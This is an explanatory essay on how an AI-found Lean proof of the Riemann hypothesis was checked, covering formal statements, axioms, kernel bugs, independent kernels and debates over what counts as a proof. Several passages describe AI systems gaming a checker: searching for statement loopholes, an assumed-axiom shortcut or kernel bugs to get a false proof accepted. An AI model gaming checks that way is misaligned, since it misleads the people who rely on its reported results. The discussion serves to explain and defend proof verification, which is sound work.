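The statement of the theorem is short. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis like this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means that the claim covers every complex number $s$ that meets the conditions that follow.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` is the first condition: the zeta function equals zero at $s$.
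- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` sets aside the trivial zeros. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this condition the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part isn't 1/2.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib's version returns about −0.98 there. That isn't zero, so the condition is redundant, but it does no harm.
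- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of $s$ is one half. Because the real part is a real number, Lean reads `1 / 2` as an ordinary fraction. Between natural numbers, Lean rounds division down, and `1 / 2` would be 0.

This leaves `riemannZeta`, which has a longer definition. A mathematician can confirm that it is the zeta function from two properties proved in Mathlib, without following the definition in detail. It equals Riemann's infinite sum whenever the real part of $s$ is above 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem, only the zeta function has both properties.

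The statement is also older than Claude's proof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

There is even a way to avoid the zeta function altogether. Volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to get Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, as Maier explains. It says that for every whole number $n$ above 5,040,

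$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of all the numbers that divide $n$, and $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. For $n = 10{,}080$ the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,900. At 5,040 itself the inequality just fails, with 19,344 on the left and about 19,237 on the right. Someone who doubted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could read this statement instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and a constant.

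### Wrong statements

Few mistakes in Lean are as easy to make as those with subtraction. Consider this statement:

```lean
theorem one_less (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n
```

The statement is false at $n = 0$, although it looks obviously true. The natural numbers have no negative members, and Lean still has to return a natural number for `0 - 1`, so it returns 0. The statement then reduces to $0 < 0$. It is true for every other $n$. Adding the assumption that $n$ is above 0 repairs it, as does using the integers, where `0 - 1` is −1.

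This mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the theorem. The same quirk can also make a false-looking statement provable:

```lean
theorem same_after_subtracting : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

A reader thinking of ordinary arithmetic would take this to mean that some number stays the same when 1 is subtracted from it. Lean accepts it, with 0 as the example. If the Lean statement of an open problem contains such a subtraction, the problem might have a "solution" that relies only on this quirk. This is a particular worry with AI, because a long search for anything the kernel accepts may well find an accidental easy case. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

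Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, gives another example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted eight days before the Riemann release. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard's example is a first attempt to state the theorem in Lean. It allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be any natural numbers, including 0, so the statement is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Someone who knows Lean would spot this quickly, since the whole statement takes two lines.

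Other statements take far longer to check. When Buzzard wrote, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because Mathlib didn't yet have the necessary concepts. The AI company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's Lean statement relied on around 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

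Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A slip in one of the definitions would probably have left a group out of the list or put a wrong one in, and the statement would then be false and have no proof. But this argument does not rule out a slip that leaves the statement true but easier to prove than intended, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for one.

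Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. Buzzard counted about 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI supplied some Lean code with each paper and never said that the code covered the main result. Still, a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a famous conjecture could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

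### Added axioms and changed definitions

Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file. The following two lines "prove" the Riemann hypothesis:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

Lean accepts a proof that assumes the theorem itself as an axiom. The kernel is working correctly, since the theorem does follow from the axioms. The placeholder `sorry` has a similar effect. It lets people leave a gap in a proof while they work on the rest, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom and prints a warning.

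The remedy is the command `#print axioms riemann`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those in other files. A normal Mathlib proof uses at most three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as a single object, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third is the axiom of choice, which lets them pick a member of any nonempty collection without giving a rule for the choice. Most mathematicians accept all three.

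A file could also redefine a term, whether by mistake or to deceive. If someone changed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, the final line could still read `RiemannHypothesis` but mean something else. A program called Comparator, which Reservoir's *Comparator* describes as "a trustworthy judge for Lean proofs," checks for such changes. A person first writes a short challenge file that contains only the statement. Comparator then builds the challenge file and the submitted proof separately, each in a sandbox that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. According to Ecosyste.ms, it next confirms that every definition the statement uses is the same in both versions and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and then has the kernel check the proof again.

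### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Lean accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

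Lean's creator explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that no correct proof can establish. Anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who knew about the bug could have "proved" both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

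The usual safeguard is to run the proof through a second kernel that someone else wrote. Here this failed too, since Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a kernel by Chris Bailey. Nanoda did check the part that Lean had skipped, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug that had already been fixed in the current version.

Lawrence Paulson, a creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against the whole approach. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

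A better answer to this objection came two days later, when de Moura reported that an AI model specialized in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs were found by a deliberate search, and none had led mathematicians to accept a false theorem. But they show that a second kernel can catch errors that the first one misses.

How much a second kernel adds depends on how different it is from the first. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. An AI system searching for a proof that several kernels wrongly accept may also find a combination of bugs that would almost never coincide by chance. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone explicitly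 asked it to.

Breitner still wanted a stronger guarantee, and over the summer and autumn developed con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. It also doesn't cover errors in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust. De Moura argues that a single compiler bug is unlikely to affect both con-leche and the Rust version, con-ron.

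Relying on con-leche is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, and Claude both wrote con-leche and found the Riemann proof. Someone who suspected Claude of exploiting a flaw in Lean should give more weight to nanoda, which has a separate origin, though the same proof can be run through more than one checker.

### How the Riemann proof fared

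Volunteers ran all of these checks within days of the release. The table combines results from the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement with those that Rubinstein and Maier reported.

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The statement means something else | Experts in Lean and number theory read Mathlib's definitions | It is the classical Riemann hypothesis |
| The code is incomplete | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
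| The proof assumes something extra | A list of the axioms it uses | Only the three standard ones |
| The code changes a definition | Two separate comparison tools | The theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly |
| A step is invalid | Lean's kernel went through every file | It accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron | All four accepted the proof |

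nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. The volunteers exported the proof as plain data before running the independent kernels, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among those that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, some runs of that kernel on the full export were still going on the morning of November 22. The two accounts probably refer to different runs, since the kernel had by then accepted every file individually. A shortened version of the proof with an identical statement passed all six of Lean's kernels on November 26.

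The extra kernels mattered more than usual because parts of the code skip the checks that Lean normally makes before it hands a proof to the kernel. Skipping them is allowed, but it means that only the kernels could catch a bad step in those parts. The false Collatz proof had relied on getting past the same early checks. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, several kernels with different code would all have to accept the same invalid step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

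### The written proof may still be wrong

Most of the year's other computer-checked results also came with a paper, but the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the proof in the company's paper.

A theorem can easily pass a computer check even though its written proof is wrong. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, so if a written step is wrong, the system may find another way to reach the same conclusion. The theorem would still be true, but a mathematician who studied the paper to learn why would be studying a faulty argument.

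Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because written mathematics is ambiguous. They show that resolving these ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve. The result is about all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its Lean version. Alpöge had published no written proof of the Riemann result, so there was no text to mistranslate.

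A Lean check still seems to be useful evidence about a paper. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew from the October release had a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code, as Buzzard noted on Xena.

### Is trust in Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has verified. But in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know such a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

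Friedman's standard comes from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt. This is too strict for most of life, since even the senses can mislead, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can often meet it because their subject is abstract. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture one that crosses it three times, and becomes convinced when the attempt fails.

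Friedman also uses the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, who concedes only when the argument leaves no choice. Mathematicians learn to play both parts. In Friedman's view, Lean mechanizes the skeptic's part. But someone who only reads that Lean accepted a proof hasn't raised any objections or heard any replies, so they gain none of the understanding that the dialogue normally produces.

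Friedman is right that nearly everyone who believes the Riemann proof relies on other people: the programmers who wrote the kernels, the number theorists who read the definitions and the volunteers who ran the checks. But mathematicians also routinely use published theorems whose proofs they have never read, and by his standard they don't know those theorems either. Friedman describes a good way to understand a theorem, but it is a very demanding test of whether one may rely on it.

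Unlike an expert's word, a computer check is also something a doubter can repeat. Rubinstein published the scripts for this purpose. But some checks are hard to repeat. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In practice, most mathematicians would have to take someone else's word for a check of that size.

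In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, asks a more basic question. He starts from David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which is about a century old. A proof is a list of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$. Each $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, $A_j$ and "$A_j$ implies $A_i$." Under this definition a proof doesn't need a reader, and an AI system can obviously produce one. Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but the Riemann proof fits the same idea.

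Yet Nesterov calls it "a convenient lie" that mathematicians work this way, since he knows of nobody who has submitted a paper with proofs in Hilbert's form. He compares proofs to computer programs. Nobody can look at a neural network's numbers and explain how it recognizes a cat, but everyone agrees that it is a program, because it runs. If people used the word "proof" in the same way, nobody would dispute that 17 million unreadable lines can be a proof.

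Many mathematicians and philosophers don't use the word "proof" that way. Cutts recalls that a year before the Riemann release, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis wouldn't be a proof at all, because the point of a proof is understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, similarly require that a proof be something people can share and understand. This view goes back at least to the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton in the 1970s. The dispute is about what counts as a proof, so someone could accept Ellenberg's definition and still be very confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

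Proofs by people also require trust. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that these proofs often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. A referee has to judge whether a paper gives enough detail to count as a proof, and this judgment is subjective, as Computational Complexity (2026) notes. Experts can usually tell whether an idea is sensible and whether a gap is easy to fill. A kernel can't do this, but it checks every step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

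Even the best mathematicians sometimes want a computer to check their proofs. Some top mathematicians accepted the Fields medallist Peter Scholze's proof of a well-known conjecture before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake. Later, Scholze had lingering doubts about another of his proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team found only minor errors and finished without fully understanding the proof.

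## How do mathematicians come to accept a proof, and what has AI changed?

Mathematicians usually accept a proof gradually, as more of them read it, question its author and use the result. AI has upset this process because a computer can now confirm a theorem before anyone understands the proof, and AI companies can release proofs much faster than experts can read them.

### The usual steps

A mathematical paper is supposed to explain a result as well as prove it. In *How do mathematicians verify a proof?*, the mathematician Courtney Gibbons (2026) writes that her colleagues expect authors to at least understand their own arguments.

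An author normally starts by checking the proof privately, often with a colleague who knows the area. The author then gives talks, where experts can interrupt to ask why a step works. The author also posts a preprint, a version that no journal has reviewed, usually on the website arXiv. This makes the result public and shows who had it first. A journal editor then asks other mathematicians to review the paper. If the journal publishes it, people may simplify the proof, teach it or build on it, which sometimes reveals mistakes that the reviewers missed.

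Peer review is a weaker check than it sounds. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, cites interviews with the editors of leading journals. The editors first get quick opinions on a paper's importance. A slower check for errors follows, but it does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

Peer review is neither necessary nor sufficient for mathematicians to accept a proof. Perelman posted his proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and that convinced the field. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute excluded him from its review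 and published the proof in 2021, but most mathematicians still don't accept it.

### Wiles and Hales

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, almost entirely alone, and presented a proof in lectures at Cambridge in June 1993. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that the audience applauded and newspapers announced he had solved the problem. But during peer review, questions from Nick Katz exposed a gap in the proof, which Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the result in May 1995.

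In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the reviewers reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computations.

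Hales then started a project to have a computer check his whole proof, because people could not finish checking it. The project took eleven years, according to *A new paradigm for proof checking*, and finished in 2014.

### Alessandro Masullo's manuscript

Alessandro Masullo began working on the generalized Riemann hypothesis about 12 years ago, as a graduate student at Stanford. By November 2026 he had a 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been going through it for months, and according to Gibbons they expected to spend another year on it before making it public. Ravi Vakil (2026) explained in *Hurried Announcement* that the plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for that year to polish the writing, and to have enough people check the argument before announcing it.

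Alpöge's release on November 20 ended that plan. Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), posted Masullo's draft the same day, writing that the proof was all human work and "so far looking good". According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Conrad called releasing an unfinished paper and watching an AI company take the credit "two unpalatable options".

Some mathematicians welcomed the draft. theHigherGeometer wanted the story of the day to be about human achievement and preferred reading a serious attempt of nearly a thousand pages to reading something "inscrutable" from a company's private system.

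About eight hours after the release, mathematicians who had used AI to read the draft reported problems. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press described the problems in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), drawing on a summary by the mathematician John Baez. One key calculation may be wrong, and another step doesn't follow. The part meant to derive the final result contains only placeholder text, and Masullo has not yet written down the statement or proof of the central theorem.

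Masullo says the mathematics is finished and only the writing remains. But he also says the draft was not ready to submit or circulate, and that he knew it contained many errors. As of November 25, Conrad described it as undergoing major revision. The draft may contain the ideas for a proof, but until Masullo writes out the central theorem, other mathematicians have no complete argument to accept or reject.

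Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Vakil should not have announced the draft, because a post by the president of the AMS looked like an endorsement. Calegari had heard rumours of very ambitious claims by Masullo since about 2017. He doubted them, but had never met Masullo and acknowledged that he could be wrong. He also gave little weight to the AI reports of serious errors, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix.

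The private stage of checking is meant to prevent this sort of confusion. Masullo had found an expert reader willing to spend months on his work, and neither of them had claimed in public that it was finished. Releasing the draft early exposed its errors, but it also showed that his approach predated Alpöge's announcement, which would have been harder to establish a year later.

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Calegari disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In his view, Conrad's standard dates from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

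A commenter on Calegari's post pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. Buzzard told Live Science that this is common, and that in a paper with 20 authors, each may understand only their own part. But in those cases somebody understood each part. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it probably had large parts that no person had followed. Conrad is right that this breaks with normal practice. But keeping the proof secret would have left other mathematicians working on a problem that Alpöge knew had been solved, and would not have helped anyone understand the proof.

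### The 1979 argument

The idea that a proof needs readers is much older than these AI systems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that software does what its designers intended.

The 1979 paper "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because people have read its proof, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it, not because a formal derivation exists. It also argued that nobody would do this with a long and tedious proof about a computer program, so such a proof could never earn the same trust.

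A simple calculation shows why readers matter. Suppose a proof contains an error, and each reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing it. Two reviewers will catch the error 36% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 readers catches it is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%.$$

A famous theorem is much safer to rely on because it attracts many readers, while an obscure one may never have more than two.

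Real readers are not independent, though, because they trust the same people. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered that a well-known paper he published in 1991 contained a false claim. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it looks like arguments they already know. According to Fukui, Voevodsky spent his last years working on foundations for computer-checked mathematics. He agreed with DeMillo and Lipton about how mathematicians come to believe theorems but didn't think that process was reliable enough.

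In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) returned to their argument after OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while the attention needed to judge it is as scarce as ever, and that a proof nobody can read isn't really a proof. Their objections concern the formal statement, the checking software and the usefulness of the result.

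### Is the formal statement right?

DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula to illustrate the danger of a faulty definition. According to the formula, the number of corners of a flat-faced solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, always equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler proved this in the 1750s but had no way to rule out solids with holes or cavities. A picture frame made of four pieces with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they had a definition that excluded such cases.

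This shows how hard it is to get definitions right, but it is an odd argument against computer checking, because Euler's proof was a human one. To state the formula in Lean, someone would first have to define "solid". If the definition allowed picture frames, the theorem would be false and every attempt to prove it would fail, so people would have noticed the problem much sooner.

DeMillo and Lipton predict that for truly interesting theorems the definitions will never settle, and that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*." The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this, because Lean accepted it with a definition that experts had already examined. DeMillo and Lipton's paper mentions the hypothesis but not the proof.

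The history of that definition supports their broader point. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed a weakness in an early version, which depended on the value that Lean gave the zeta function at 1. Nobody had deliberately chosen that value, and if it had happened to be zero, the stated hypothesis would have been trivially false. Other mathematicians later worked out the value and excluded the point 1. People read the definition, doubted it and improved it, which is the kind of social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe. This was manageable because the definition was much shorter than the proof.

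The objection is stronger when nobody has examined the statement in advance, as with many of the October papers. Fukui agrees that a proof deserves more scrutiny if its author also chose the formal statement.

### Who checks the checker?

According to DeMillo and Lipton, a mathematician who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it has to trust the AI model, its translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert hidden instructions into the programs it builds, so reading a program's source code can't establish that the program is safe.

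The AI model doesn't belong on this list, since the kernel checks whatever it produces. The kernel and the software beneath it are a real concern, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. DeMillo and Lipton say the second kernel, nanoda, failed to catch it because of "shared architectural blind spots", but the two kernels had unrelated bugs.

DeMillo and Lipton's most serious worry is what they call a "Single Point of Collapse." One false lemma in a shared library could let a computer accept any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. If AI systems add millions of lemmas that nobody reads, such an error might go unnoticed for a long time.

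Ordinary mathematics has a milder version of this problem. An uncorrected error in a foundational argument can undermine an entire body of later work, as *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out. But a library of computer-checked proofs is far easier to repair than a century of journal articles, because once programmers fix a kernel, they can rerun it on the whole library and get a list of every proof that fails.

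Human checking has no final authority either. As Fukui remarks, the only check on referees was more referees.

### What use is an unreadable proof?

DeMillo and Lipton then suppose that the statement and the software are both perfect, and ask, "So what?" A Lean check conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified. They consider a proof's usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new technique from it.

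They anticipate the reply that hundreds of results assumed the Riemann hypothesis and now hold without that assumption. They argue that mathematicians don't systematically go through the literature deleting "if" clauses, and that a result of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then..." was already valid.

Knowing only that a theorem is true can be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that is certain to be right only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. In a later version by Eric Bach, a computer repeats a simple calculation for every whole number up to $2(\ln n)^2$, which is about 106,000 repetitions for a 100-digit number $n$. Before November, a number that wasn't prime could in principle have passed every time. The Riemann proof rules that out, whether or not anyone understands it. The practical gain is small because computers already had other reliable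 tests.

Mathematicians have been able to understand some AI proofs and build on them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October 19, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its partial Riemann result, experts had worked through the proof, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering." Will Sawin improved OpenAI's construction for the unit distance problem. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) described OpenAI's October papers as "atrociously written" and sometimes wrong, but also found "tremendous ideas" in them.

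The objection fits the full Riemann proof better. For now, most mathematicians have learned from it that the hypothesis is true and little else. Emily Riehl, a mathematician on Science Friday's programme *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*, expects people to look for another proof when the first doesn't explain its result. She says mathematicians celebrate new proofs of old theorems almost as much as new theorems. DeMillo and Lipton themselves give the example of Erdős and Atle Selberg, who won praise for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after it was first proved. An unreadable proof may therefore prompt a search for a readable one, and need not be the "dead end" that DeMillo and Lipton describe.

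They also propose that, as a test, AI companies choose one result, submit an abstract to an AMS meeting, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. The AMS accepts all reasonable abstracts. This would be a good way to find out whether anyone at the company understands the result, but it is a weak test of correctness, because Wiles presented his proof to experts in a whole series of lectures and the gap went unnoticed.

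### Which parts of a reviewer's job can Lean do?

Fukui agrees with the 1979 paper that acceptance is social, but replies that people no longer have to check every step themselves. A journal asks its reviewers whether the argument is correct, whether the theorem is the one the authors claim, whether it matters and whether others can follow the proof. Their answers also help decide who gets credit. Lean can settle whether the argument is correct, but people still have to judge the rest.

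A magic square is a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Nobody knows whether a 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical training, sent a journal a 60-page proof that it can't, but the proof failed. A reviewer declined to look for the error, saying that proofs of this kind almost always contain one and that few experts would spend time finding it. The reviewer suggested writing the proof in Lean with the help of AI.

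Fukui did so and found the gap. The argument needed certain expressions never to equal a square number, but the paper had shown only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is not enough. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of any polynomial, but at $t = 0$ it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean had accepted the rest of the argument on the assumption that the missing claim was true, so Fukui could see exactly what remained to prove.

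The reviewer had correctly guessed that the proof was wrong, but only the attempt to formalize it showed where. Formalization also moved the work of checking from the reviewer to the author, which seems fair when the author is making an unlikely claim. One failed proof can't show how often this will work, and Lean still lacks the definitions needed for many areas of mathematics. But Fukui makes a good case that human reviewers shouldn't have to check a long proof line by line when those definitions exist.

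### How much work is it to review 722 papers?

Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* raises the hope that quick computer checks will help experts cope with the growing volume of research. If a careful review takes 40 hours, reviewing the 722 manuscripts in the October release would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The 40 hours is only an assumption, and is surely too low for the 199-page paper on the partial Riemann result. Journals often use two reviewers, which would double the total.

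Reviewers usually do this work unpaid, alongside their jobs. If each could spare 100 hours a year, 289 reviewers would need a year to review everything once. OpenAI's model took about three hours per result, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372, so each hour it ran created about 26 hours of work for reviewers.

Lean could reduce this a lot. Suppose a reviewer needs only four hours to check the statement of a paper's main theorem when it has a complete Lean proof. DeMillo and Lipton say that 162 papers in the release were machine-verified.

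| Papers with a complete Lean proof | Hours of review | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28,880 | 14.4 |
| 162 | 23,048 | 11.5 |
| All 722 | 2,888 | 1.4 |

The released Lean proofs save only about a fifth of the work of checking, but they would save nine-tenths if every paper had one. At Binder's average of $940 for a Lean proof, formalizing the other 560 papers would cost about $530,000. The cost might well be higher, since OpenAI's model may have left the hardest ones unformalized. Even so, it would be a modest expense for OpenAI and would save mathematicians about ten years of checking. A company that publishes hundreds of proofs at once should probably formalize them first. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the results are important and explain them to others.

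Volunteers currently do much of the work of checking and explaining AI proofs. Geoff Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* that these proofs had left mathematicians with "a lot of extra homework". Critics of a Caltech event where participants would use AI to attack open problems complained in *Open Letter about the Mathathon* that companies take the prestige while mathematicians verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or credit. On October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *oai-math-revised* that they found OpenAI's papers hard to understand and that some had too few citations. They invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers and asked for reviewers in each field.

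DeMillo and Lipton insist that mathematicians have no duty to read any of it, and that whoever produces a result must show that it matters. That rule is reasonable for most papers, but it is harder to follow for someone who has spent years on a problem that OpenAI says it has solved, because they need to know whether the proof is right before deciding what to do next.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

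On October 1, five days before OpenAI's release, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope." These figures cover physics, computer science and other fields as well as mathematics.

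Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't too surprising, because the cap restrains people who post many papers a month but can't stop growth from more people posting one or two. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach that number, and coauthors can take turns submitting. A single month is also too short to tell how many papers there would have been without the cap.

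Under arXiv's limit of two papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post 722 manuscripts. OpenAI published its 722 on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the limit doesn't apply. The limit may protect arXiv's moderators, but it saves little time for mathematicians who feel they have to read what AI companies release elsewhere.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions received much closer attention than most of the October papers. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November and published their assessment as *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, an omission that no proof checker could have detected.

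Few results can get this treatment. If five experts spent 40 hours each on every one of the 372 problems in the October release, the work would take about 37 person-years. Mathematicians will have to reserve such committees for the most important results and rely on Lean and ordinary reviewers for the rest.

DeMillo and Lipton distrust hand-picked reviewers who know where a paper came from and what verdict the company that chose them expects. Anonymous review would be hard to arrange for a famous problem, because everyone in the field would recognize the result. Publishing the assessment is a partial remedy, since other experts can then examine the committee's reasons for accepting the proof.

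## Can mathematicians digest the proofs that AI finds?

Mathematicians have digested some of the year's AI proofs, mostly when experts in the right field could read them. They haven't managed this with the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying in November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

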